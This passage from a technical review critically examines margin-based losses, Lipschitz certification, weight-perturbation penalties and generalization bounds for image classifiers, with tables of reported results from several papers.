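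These experiments do not separate the effect of the annealing factor from the rest of the new loss. The loss also adds an offset and a temperature to plain cross-entropy, and either could be responsible for the improvement. Lai and colleagues did vary β alone, in a LipConvNet on CIFAR-100. As β rose from 1 to 7, certified accuracy barely changed at 36/255 (35.5% to 35.7%) and fell steadily at 108/255, from 17.2% to 16.1%. They did not test β = 0, which would show what annealing adds. Stronger annealing does seem to lower certified accuracy at the largest radii, as one would expect from a factor that stops rewarding them.

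They also compared annealing with the certificate term. In LipConvNets with two other types of layer, the results on CIFAR-100 differed by less than one percentage point. With one type, certified accuracy at 36/255 rose from 34.3% to 34.7% and clean accuracy fell from 48.1% to 47.5%.

All of these certificates are for Euclidean distance. When Lai and colleagues instead used AutoAttack to change every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8/255, the large BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0%. The best interval-trained networks in their comparison had a certified accuracy of 35.3% against changes of that size, but their clean accuracies were about 50%, compared with BRONet's 81.6%.

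In the training-set histograms of Lai and colleagues, no margin exceeded 2, even with a larger λ in the certificate term. They take this as confirmation of their theorem about limited complexity, but a ceiling on the margins would also follow from the simpler two-point argument in the previous section, so the histograms are not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Training on the pairwise radius

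The losses above work on margins and leave the Lipschitz constant to the architecture or the offset. In 2023, Fazlyab and colleagues put the certified radius itself into the loss. Their radius is the smallest of the ratios $m_{yj}/L_{yj}$ over all competitors j. A plain minimum depends on one competitor at a time, so they used a smooth version,

$$R_t(x)=-\frac1t\ln\sum_{j\ne y}\exp\left(-t\,\frac{m_{yj}(x)}{L_{yj}}\right),$$

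and trained on cross-entropy plus λ g(R_t) for correctly classified examples, where g is a decreasing function. Rescaling the last layer cannot reduce this penalty, because it leaves the ratios unchanged.

The smooth radius never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most ln(K − 1)/t for K classes. If nine competing classes all have a ratio of 1, then with t = 10 the smooth value is 0.78. That shortfall of 0.22 is larger than a target radius of 0.14, so a target that small requires a much larger t.

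They tested the method both by certification and by PGD attacks on the input. Leino's method, which adds an abstention output, is a useful comparison because it used networks of the same design:

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Leino and colleagues | 92.9% | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 96.3% | 88.0% | 63.4% |
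| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Leino and colleagues | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 74.8% | 72.3% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Leino and colleagues | 35.5% | 32.3% | 22.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 24.0% | 23.0% | 18.0% |

On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class set of small photographs, Fazlyab and colleagues' result was below four of the five rival results in their own table, though they call it "on par with the state-of-the-art". Their network's clean accuracy was also more than eleven points lower than Leino's.

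The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new loss, because the method also uses the tighter Lipschitz bound described in an earlier section. On the paper's MNIST network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified barely 1% of the images at a radius of 1.58, whereas the tighter bound certified 63.4%. The network was the same, so this difference comes entirely from the bound. Accuracy under attack does not depend on the certification bound and is also higher with the paper's training method, which suggests that the network really is more robust. But the figures for competing methods come from the papers that introduced them, and the attacks may not have been equally strong.

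Fazlyab and colleagues also measured how much the pairwise constants helped. On MNIST, their bound gave an average of 64 for the constants $L_{yj}$. Adding the constants of the two logits gave 213, and √2 times the constant of the whole network gave 420. For the same margins, the pairwise constants allow a radius more than six times as large as the √2 rule. They require a computation for each pair of classes, which the paper lists as a limitation when there are many classes.

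### Larger networks and more training images

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies for Lipschitz networks as of late 2026. The network's weight matrices stay exactly length-preserving because training moves them only within the set of such matrices. The network also uses shifts of the image features instead of convolutions. These changes made it practical to train networks with one to two billion parameters.

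They took the loss unchanged from earlier work. It is called EMMA, and it resembles the offset loss except that the size of the offset depends on the competing class, so that the pressure falls on the competitor that is actually close. The improvement over earlier networks therefore comes from architecture and scale, and the experiments do not isolate a margin term. The CIFAR-10 results, all certified, were:

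| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | At 36/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prach and Lampert | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| Lai and colleagues | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| Hu and colleagues | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| Hu and colleagues | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| Lai and colleagues | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
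| Hu and colleagues | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |

Prach and Lampert, who introduced the temperature, still have the best result at 108/255 among networks trained without generated images. Their network's clean accuracy was about ten points lower than that of the networks in the later papers. A loss that favours wide margins would be expected to trade clean accuracy for robustness in this way, but the architectures differ too much to attribute the results to the loss alone.

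Increasing the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered certified accuracy at the largest radius by 2.6. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset, so they added images generated by a diffusion model. Four million such images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. Switching that network to the annealing loss then changed the figure by less than 0.1 points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy. The returns are logarithmic, so each further gain of that size requires doubling the set again.

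On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained one two-billion-parameter network for a test radius of 36/255 and another for a radius of 1. They set the largest training radius to 1.5 times the test radius, so the second network's target was about seven times as large. The first network had 57.0% clean and 41.2% certified accuracy, and the second had 41.0% and 22.4%. Clean accuracy was 16 points lower with the larger target, though other training settings may have differed as well.

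The best earlier Lipschitz network in Hu and colleagues' comparison had a certified accuracy of 14.2% at a radius of 1. At a radius of 36/255, they report a lead of 3% over BRONet without generated images. The advance is smaller than this suggests, because BRONet had already reached 40.7% with generated images and 86 million parameters. The larger network used no generated images on ImageNet, so it may have room to improve.

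Scale alone improved accuracy on a subset of 400 ImageNet classes. At a fixed depth of 32 layers, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, and clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7%. None of the loss comparisons above improved both figures by that much.

These certificates assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses this and favours methods that bound the spectral norms from above. Hu and colleagues train with 16-bit numbers, which is fast but imprecise. Brau and colleagues point out that the validity of the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic used throughout training as well as on the final certification step.

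### Penalties for sensitivity to weight changes

To make networks robust to weight perturbation, Tsai and colleagues train on a loss with three parts:

$$\text{CE}+\lambda\max_{j\neq y}\eta_{yj}(x)+\mu\sum_{k=1}^L(R_k+C_k).$$

Here $\eta_{yj}$ is their all-layer bound on how far the pairwise class margin can shift when each weight changes by up to ε. The last term is the penalty on row and column sums that they derive from their Rademacher bound. Neither added term contains the margin, so cross-entropy is still the only term that widens it. The other two are meant to limit how fast the margin can shrink.

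With λ = 1 and a valid η, the first two parts of the loss would be an upper bound on the worst cross-entropy that any allowed weight change can cause. On MNIST, Tsai and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.0125 and ε = 0.01. Since η is roughly proportional to ε, this is about the penalty that the full bound would give for weight changes of only 0.000125. The loss is therefore better understood as a regulariser whose form comes from the theorem. The error in the multi-layer bound, described earlier, is also less important here because a penalty can be useful without being a valid certificate.

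The networks were tested only by attack, using 200 steps of PGD on the weights instead of the input. A stronger attack could find more damaging weight changes, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than the figures below. The MNIST experiments used the four-layer network from the earlier discussion of the norm penalty.

| Largest change per weight | Standard training | Three-part loss | Training on attacked weights |
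|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 70.3% | 80.3% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 19.0% | 50.2% | 12% |
| 0.01 | 9.7% | 39.8% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 8.9% | 39.6% | 12% |

The improvement over standard training is large, but it should be read with caution for two reasons. Training on attacked weights gave accuracies close to the 10% expected from guessing, so this baseline apparently failed to learn the task. With the three-part loss, accuracy stayed almost the same when the allowed change doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, whereas a network that is already losing half its accuracy at 0.005 would normally keep getting worse. The attack may have stalled, perhaps because many ReLUs had switched off and left it without a gradient to follow.

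Tsai and colleagues tested the two penalties separately and together. Either one alone improved accuracy under attack. The right combination improved it further, giving about twice the standard network's area under the curve of accuracy against attack size. Results were worse when λ and μ were both too large or both too small.

The norm penalty helped even on its own. These networks have no bias terms, so shrinking all the weights evenly would have made the networks less robust to weight changes of a fixed size. The penalty must also have changed how the weights were arranged.

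A variant that used the logarithms of the row and column sums performed about as well, and sometimes slightly better. The theorem contains a product of these sums, and the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so this variant is closer to the theorem.

On CIFAR-10 the cost was much higher. The network had two convolutional and three ordinary layers, and every run except the standard one used μ = 0.0001:

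| λ, in units of 0.0001 | No weight change | Attack of 0.001 | Attack of 0.0025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 58.7% | 13.1% | 10.0% |
| 3.24 | 51.1% | 33.9% | 11.6% |
| 4.5 | 47.3% | 36.8% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 42.7% | 38.7% | 11.5% |
| 5.5 | 42.8% | 32.9% | 17.1% |
| 6 | 38.2% | 30.2% | 17.6% |

At λ = 0.0005, the network kept nine tenths of its accuracy under an attack of 0.001, but it had already lost 16 points before any attack. Larger values of λ improved neither figure. The last column moves up and down without a clear pattern, which suggests that chance differences between runs matter at this scale. Both penalties were applied together, so the experiment does not show the effect of each one. The starting accuracy of 58.7% is also low for CIFAR-10, so it is unclear whether the method would help a modern network.

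Quantisation is a more practical test because rounding is not designed to make the network fail. When Tsai and colleagues stored the weights with only 2 bits, the standard network lost 85.1 points of accuracy and the robust one lost 28.7. The robust network took modestly longer to train, at 6.7 seconds per pass through the data instead of 5.1.

### Is the norm penalty better than weight decay?

Tsai and colleagues tested how the norm penalty affects generalisation by training on only 1,000 MNIST images. As μ increased, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack narrowed, as their theorem suggests, but test accuracy did not rise steadily. With λη computed for weight changes of 0.05, test accuracy under an attack of 0.001 fell from 68.0% at μ = 0 to 67.1% at μ = 0.008, so training accuracy must have fallen by more for the gap to narrow.

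They conclude that only their loss both narrows the gap and improves robustness. The supplement to their paper doesn't support this. It repeats the experiment with L2 weight decay in place of the row and column sums. The results under an attack of 0.001, for networks trained with ε = 0.01, were:

| μ | Accuracy with row and column sums | Accuracy with L2 decay | Gap with L2 decay, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
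| 0 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 5.9 |
| 0.002 | 72.9% | 74.7% | 3.6 |
| 0.004 | 75.1% | 71.6% | 0.9 |
| 0.006 | 72.0% | 68.9% | 5.1 |
| 0.008 | 72.5% | 63.7% | 5.5 |

The best accuracies, 75.1% and 74.7%, are nearly the same. At μ = 0.004, weight decay nearly closed the gap and still raised accuracy by more than three points. It did worse at larger values of μ, but the same μ does not make the two penalties equally strong. Under the stronger attack of 0.002, the new penalty led more clearly, with a best accuracy of 61.3% against 58.1% for weight decay.

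The comparison with an L1 penalty, which penalizes the sum of all absolute weights, is even less fair. Training with the L1 penalty failed at every μ above 0.002, but this penalty can be far stronger at a given μ, because in a layer with 128 neurons the sum of all absolute weights can be up to 128 times the largest row sum. Tsai and colleagues say in the main text that an L1 penalty would also fit their theory.

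A more basic problem is the variation between runs. At μ = 0, all three penalties vanish, so the three experiments should train the same network apart from chance. Their accuracies under attack at μ = 0 were nevertheless quite different:

| ε in training | Attack | Row and column sums | L2 experiment | L1 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 55.1% | 52.9% | 43.5% |
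| 0.05 | 0.001 | 68.0% | 65.8% | 38.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.002 | 55.5% | 47.6% | 27.8% |

Results differ by up to 30 points between supposedly identical settings, which is much more than most of the differences between penalties. Tsai and colleagues did not repeat their experiments with different random seeds, so it is unclear whether the new penalty beats weight decay. Training ten networks for each setting would probably answer this, and would take very little compute because the networks are so small.

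### Margins and bit errors

Some recent work uses the margin to protect networks against hardware faults. A common defence is to flip random bits during training so that the network learns to tolerate the errors. This requires a random decision for every stored bit and can lower accuracy at high error rates. In *MCEL*, Yayla and Kumar (2026) propose a margin-based cross-entropy that needs no bit flips in training. A single parameter sets the margin.

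Experiments with the new loss covered four image datasets and four network designs, with weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 bits. The reported accuracy gains reach 15% when 1% of the bits are wrong. This error rate is severe because, with 8-bit weights, about 8% of all weights contain at least one flipped bit, and 1% of all weights have their most significant bit flipped. The new loss replaces ordinary cross-entropy, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the margin change. The experiments measure tolerance to bit errors but do not certify it.

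Yayla and Kumar first argue that the gap to the runner-up class determines error tolerance. They then aim to widen the gaps to all the other classes, because an error can also raise the score of a class further behind. This agrees with the pairwise bounds for weight changes.

The argument that margins should ideally be as large as possible leaves out the scale of the weights. If the quantisation step grows in proportion to the last layer's weights, larger weights widen the margins without making the network any more tolerant of flipped bits. A margin target protects against bit errors only if something else, such as a fixed range for the weights, stops training from reaching the target by scaling them up.

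This may also help to explain a result that Yayla and Kumar report. An earlier hinge loss, which penalises any margin below a set target, worked well for binarised networks, whose weights can take only two values. When they applied it to networks with more bits, accuracy dropped substantially and training often failed. They attribute this to the different activations and the larger number of weight levels. But two fixed weight values also fix the scale of the logits, so a target margin means the same thing throughout training. With more levels and an adjustable scale, the meaning of that target can change as the network trains.

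## Measurements on trained networks: whether margins and norms predict test error and robustness

Across trained networks, larger margins are only weakly associated with lower test error, and larger norm products often accompany lower test error, the opposite of what the theory suggests. Within a single robustly trained network, though, logit margins usually rank examples well by their distance to the decision boundary in input space.

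### Random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them, with the same settings as before. These are their results without weight decay or image augmentation:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels |
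|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.8% | 100% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.1% | 99.8% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.4% | 100% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.5% | 99.3% |

Test accuracy after training on random labels was about 10%, the chance level. On ImageNet, a larger network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels across 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the Rademacher complexity of such networks' predictions must be close to its maximum of 1, which makes the standard bound vacuous. They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n examples with d input entries each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this takes about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table.

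The result covers networks with no limit on their weights, so a bound based on norms and margins could still work. But weight decay, the usual way to limit the norms, was not what made these networks generalise. Removing it never changed test accuracy by more than 1.6 percentage points, and most of the networks could fit random labels even with weight decay switched on. (AlexNet could not.)

Fitting random labels gives only a rough estimate of Rademacher complexity, because training may not find the best fit. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls the exact calculation infeasible for modern networks and uses random-label accuracy as a substitute.

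The training method also affects estimated complexity. *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* (2020) repeated the experiment with self-adaptive training, which gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions. Networks trained this way did not fit random labels, and their estimated complexity fell towards zero as the training set grew. The architecture can still represent every labelling, but this method does not produce the networks that fit random labels. A guarantee would therefore need a bound on the set of networks the method can produce, which the experiment does not provide.

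### Comparing measures across thousands of networks

Bounds that are too large to use as guarantees might still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures to see whether they did, in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width) and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for every combination, 2,187 in all. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to over 10,000. They stopped training when the cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not explain the results.

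The scores are Kendall rank correlations between each measure and the generalisation gap. A pair of networks agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and the score is the share of all pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. A score of 0.124 means that about 56% of pairs agree, and −0.537 means that about 23% do.

A measure can get a good score just by tracking one influential setting. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting, and averaged the scores over the seven settings:

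| Measure | All pairs | One setting changed |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The spectral bound here is similar to the one by Bartlett and colleagues. It was negatively correlated with the generalization gap for all seven settings, most strongly for depth (−0.908). Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps but larger products of norms. Dropout also tended to increase the norms while reducing the gap.

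The margin did better than the spectral bound but was still not a good predictor. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure based on each network's depth, and random in every other respect, would score 0.362 over all pairs and 0.11 over pairs with one setting changed. The margin scored 0.124 and 0.121. It scored 0.758 for changes in depth, but −0.211 for weight decay and −0.593 for dropout. The dropout score was negative because more dropout went with both smaller margins and smaller generalization gaps.

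This test used the tenth-percentile margin on the training set, not divided by any norm. The stopping rule may also have weakened the result by making margins more similar across networks. If every example in a two-class problem had the same margin, a cross-entropy of 0.01 would fix that margin at 4.6.

von Berg and colleagues cite the study as finding that the margin was one of the few quantities that consistently correlated with generalisation. That is too generous, given the two negative scores. They also describe the margin as the distance to the decision boundary, but Jiang and colleagues measured gaps between logits.

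The best measure in the table, sharpness, depends on how far the weights can move, in the worst direction and relative to their own size, before training error exceeds 10%. So networks whose training error stayed low under larger weight changes tended to generalise better. This doesn't require large margins, since training error can also stay low if the logits respond weakly to weight changes.

*Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) repeated the comparison on medical images, with partly similar results. It also examined how each measure performed on its worst group of networks, and many failed completely in at least one group. Measures based on sharpness and paths were the most reliable, and those based on Frobenius norms were the least. Unlike in the earlier study, some measures based on spectral norms performed fairly well,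 so their failure on CIFAR-10 may depend on the networks and data.

Margins can also be measured inside a network, as distances to the decision boundary in its hidden layers. *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing* (2024) measured them in 138 networks that detect whether part of one photograph has been pasted into another. The detectors with the largest hidden-layer margins on their training data performed best when the test images had been post-processed. This is a harder test than ordinary generalisation, but the study covered only one task and excluded every detector with an accuracy below 75% on its original data.

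### Breiman's dilemma

Larger training margins can also accompany worse test error, as Leo Breiman found in 1999 with boosting. In boosting, the margin is the weighted vote for the correct class minus the vote against it. The leading explanation for the success of AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, was that it kept enlarging these margins. Breiman designed arc-gv, which produced larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set but had higher test error.

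Zhu, Huang and Yao (2018), in *Rethinking Breiman’s Dilemma in Neural Networks*, reproduced the effect in convolutional networks. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomised, and divided each margin by the product of the layers' spectral norms, so that growing weights could not inflate it. They compared two five-layer networks:

| Channels per layer | Parameters | Test error | Normalised training margins |
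|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92,610 | rises after about 10 passes through the data | small ones grow, large ones start to shrink after about 10 passes |
| 400 | 5.8 million | rises in a similar way | small and large ones all keep growing |

In the small network, the shrinking of the large margins could be used to decide when to stop training. The network could fit the wrong labels only by reducing its margins on examples it already classified well. The large network had enough capacity to fit the wrong labels without reducing those margins, so its training margins could not be used to decide when to stop.

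The margin bound still holds in both cases. For normalised networks its complexity term is C/γ, where C is proportional to the Rademacher complexity of all networks of that design with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. Zhu and colleagues treat C as a constant during training, so the margin error is the only part of the bound that changes. If C/γ is already above 1, the bound does not limit test error, however far the margin error falls. A wider design also allows more functions, so C cannot decrease as width grows.

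### Bounds that grow with the training set

More training data should reduce both the test error and any bound that explains it. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) checked this in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, using five-layer networks of width 1,024 trained on MNIST. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10, so that all the networks had a comparable margin.

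The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, where n is the number of training examples. The product of spectral norms grew in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. The 1/√n factor in the bounds did not offset this growth, so two bounds, including the one by Bartlett and colleagues, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of 2.7 while these bounds rose by a factor of at least 4.8. The bounds still grew with n at larger values of γ.

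*Explaining generalization in deep learning* reports no strong evidence for one possible explanation, that the networks had unusually large margins at their training points and small ones everywhere else. This pattern would require large weights without making the decision boundary complicated.

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a case in which every uniform convergence bound fails. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training error and true error for all classifiers in a class at once, on all but a fraction δ of possible training sets. Bounds based on Rademacher complexity are of this type.

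In the constructed case, each input has two parts. One is a signal 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The other is a noise vector of D Gaussian numbers with an average squared length of 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step on each of the n training examples. Its weights on the signal are then 2nu, and its weights on the noise are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

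On a training example, the signal adds 2n · 2/n = 4 to the margin. The noise adds about 32, because the weights contain a copy of that example's own noise. The weights contain no copy of a new example's noise, so that noise adds only a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when D = 1,000n. The margin is then about 4, and the classifier misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 new examples.

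If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set but keep its labels and signals, the margins become about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed set was exactly as likely to occur as the original, because Gaussian noise is symmetric.

A uniform bound cannot discard all such sets. If δ is at most 1/4, at least half of all training sets remain along with their reversed versions. Some classifier therefore has almost no true error but misclassifies every example in one of the remaining sets, so the bound must be at least the difference between the two errors, which is nearly 1. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces, because the argument uses no others.

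The linear bound from an earlier section fails in the same way. The weight vector has length about 6√n, where n is the number of examples, the inputs have length about 5.7, and the training margins are about 36. The complexity term is therefore 2 × 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 1.9, for any n.

The classifier does worse on the reversed set than on new data, which is the opposite of overfitting. The argument therefore might not apply to a bound that limited only overfitting. It does apply to Rademacher complexity, which stays the same when every random sign is flipped and so limits the difference in both directions by the same amount. Nagarajan and Kolter know of no easy way to make the existing tools limit only overfitting.

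"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) describes a ReLU network trained to distinguish points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points, test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when each training point was projected onto the other sphere and relabelled to match, the network misclassified all the projected points. Its decision boundary bulged away from each training point, in regions too small to affect test error much but sufficient to make a uniform convergence bound nearly vacuous.

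The critique is weaker for training with larger batches, where the bounds behaved better, and it does not cover training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether their own bound, which uses the average input distance, avoids the problem.

### Falling norms under a robust training loss

Tsai and colleagues answer the critique in a supplement to their paper on weight perturbation. They measured the product of the spectral norms and the spectral norm of the product of the weight matrices as the training set grew. Both measures rose under standard training, as Nagarajan and Kolter had found, but fell along with the test error under the three-part loss that Tsai and colleagues propose. Both measures fell even without the loss's penalty on row and column sums, so the penalty on margin shifts was enough to restrain the weights.

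This is a useful finding about the loss, and it is consistent with the critique, which made an exception for regularised training. Tsai and colleagues also call the bounds non-vacuous because they decrease, but a bound that falls from a million to a thousand is still vacuous. Their plots show norms on a logarithmic scale and omit the constants, margins and layer ratios needed to compute the bound.

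In fact, the printed version of their Theorem 4 cannot give a value below 1 for their four-layer network on MNIST, whatever its weights. The complexity A is at least

$$\frac{60\,\ln(n)\,\ln(2h)}{n}\,\|X\|\,\kappa,$$

with κ and ‖X‖ as in the spectral margin bound. In κ, each of the four layers contributes a ratio of at least 1, so κ is at least $4^{3/2}=8$ times the product of the spectral norms. An example's margin is at most √2 times that product times the length of the input. The product therefore cancels when one divides A by a margin that the examples can reach.

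With 60,000 images of 784 pixels, A/γ is at least 112 if every training example has a margin of at least γ. If only a fraction q of the examples do, A/γ is at least 112√q, and the remaining examples add 1 − q to the margin error. The sum of the margin error and the complexity term is therefore never below 1, however small the norms are. Getting the complexity term alone below 1 would require about 3 billion images.

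### Do logit margins rank examples by distance?

For robustness, one can check whether the examples with small margins in a single network are also the ones closest to the decision boundary. A Lipschitz constant does not guarantee this. If the margin has Lipschitz constant 1, one example could have a margin of 0.9 and a distance of 1 from the boundary in input space, while another has a margin of 0.5 and a distance of 2. Both satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but the example with the smaller margin is farther from the boundary.

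Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking examples by margin gives the same order as ranking them by distance to the decision boundary. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius, some threshold on the margin separates the examples that are robust at that radius from those that are not. The margin here is the gap between the two highest logits, so computing it does not require the correct label.

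They tested 32 robustly trained networks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. To estimate each input distance, they ran an attack that searches for the smallest perturbation that alters the prediction, where a perturbation's size is the largest change it makes to any pixel value. Such an attack can overestimate the distance but not underestimate it, so they compared the robust accuracy implied by these distances with AutoAttack's result. The two differed by about one percentage point on average.

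For 30 of the networks, Kendall's rank correlation between margin and distance was between 0.68 and 0.85. A margin threshold that caught 95% of the images vulnerable to a change of 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the safe ones. Attacking 500 images was enough to set a threshold and estimate the robust accuracy of these networks over the whole test set.

The two exceptions, by Ding and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, both came from training methods designed to increase the input distance directly:

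| | Ding and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, logit margin | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Correlation, margin divided by the row difference | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Correlation, learned score | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Safe images flagged, logit margin | 83% | 83% |
| Safe images flagged, learned score | 51% | 33% |

Dividing each pairwise class margin by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows gives the exact distance to the boundary in the last hidden layer. This barely improved the correlation, so unequal rows in the last layer were not the main problem. A small extra network, trained to predict input distance from the last hidden layer, did much better. The hidden layer therefore contained information about distance that was missing from the logits.

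Margin consistency is also separate from robustness. The network by Xu and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, one of the highest in the study, but the second-lowest correlation. Another network had a correlation of 0.83 but a robust accuracy of only 19%.

Raw margins have no common unit across networks, so each network needs its own margin threshold. On CIFAR-10, detecting 95% of vulnerable images required a threshold of 1.69 for one network and 11.04 for another.

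Ngnawé and colleagues stress that their method does not certify anything. They leave open how it would perform on inputs an attacker designs to have a large margin.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that, in 84 trained networks, including 36 transformers, images whose predicted label changed under perturbation mostly had small margins already. Measuring how predictions responded to perturbation therefore barely improved on the margin alone for detecting wrong predictions on clean images. The area under the detection curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, rose by only 0.003.

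### Minimum and average distance

Training can increase the smallest margin while reducing the average, even when margins are true input distances. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones. On linearly separable data like these, gradient descent on the logistic loss eventually finds the boundary that maximises the smallest margin, as a support vector machine does. The smallest margin rose throughout training, but the average dropped sharply in the first few passes and kept falling even after the training error reached zero.

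A simple case shows how this can happen. Write each data point as its input multiplied by its label, so that the margin is w·x. Let nine points be (2, 0) and one be (0, 1). The first gradient step from zero weights points along their sum, (18, 1), which is also the direction with the largest average distance from the decision boundary. After long training, the weights point along (1, 2).

| | Distance of the nine | Distance of the one | Average |
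|---|---|---|---|
| After the first step | 2.00 | 0.06 | 1.80 |
| After long training | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Once the nine are safely correct, the loss comes mostly from the tenth, so the boundary turns to make room for it.

Wu and Yu conclude that training makes networks more vulnerable, and they report the same pattern in deep networks, where they can only approximate the distances. But which classifier is more vulnerable depends on the size of the attack. The first classifier withstands changes of either 0.5 or 1 on nine of the ten examples, while the second withstands changes of 0.5 on all ten but changes of 1 on none.

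### Misleading logit scales

The scale of the logits can also distort measurements of robustness, because many attacks follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, which depends on the softmax probabilities. Multiplying the logits (5, 3, 1) by 100 raises the margin from 2 to 200 and makes the probabilities of the other two classes so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, and a simple attack has no direction to follow. The network looks robust, although the scaling changes neither its decisions nor the distances from inputs to the decision boundary.

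Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained networks at a high softmax temperature and reset it to 1 afterwards, which inflated the logits. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated it in 2016 with attacks that worked on the logits directly.

Very small logits cause a different problem. Dividing them all by 1,000 shrinks the gradient by a similar factor, so an attack whose steps are proportional to the gradient hardly changes the input. Attacks with a fixed step size avoid this.

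A loss that ignores scale deals with both problems. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) gives the formula for one, the difference-of-logits ratio:

$$-\frac{f_y-\max_{j\ne y}f_j}{f_{(1)}-f_{(3)}},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. For (5, 3, 1) with the first class correct, it is −2/4 = −0.5, and multiplying the logits by any positive number leaves it at −0.5. The attack succeeds when it pushes the ratio above zero. AutoAttack uses this loss in one of its attacks.

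Papers that penalise small margins sometimes check for inflated logits. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) reports that its penalty raised margins on CIFAR-100 by 58% but the length of the logit vector by only 5%. This rules out simple rescaling of the outputs. It does not show that the input distances grew by 58%, because the logits could also have become more sensitive to the input while staying about the same size. The Lipschitz constant of the margin would be a better comparison. (Logit length is not a stable reference anyway, since adding a constant to every logit changes the length and leaves the margins alone.)

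### Wider networks and stability

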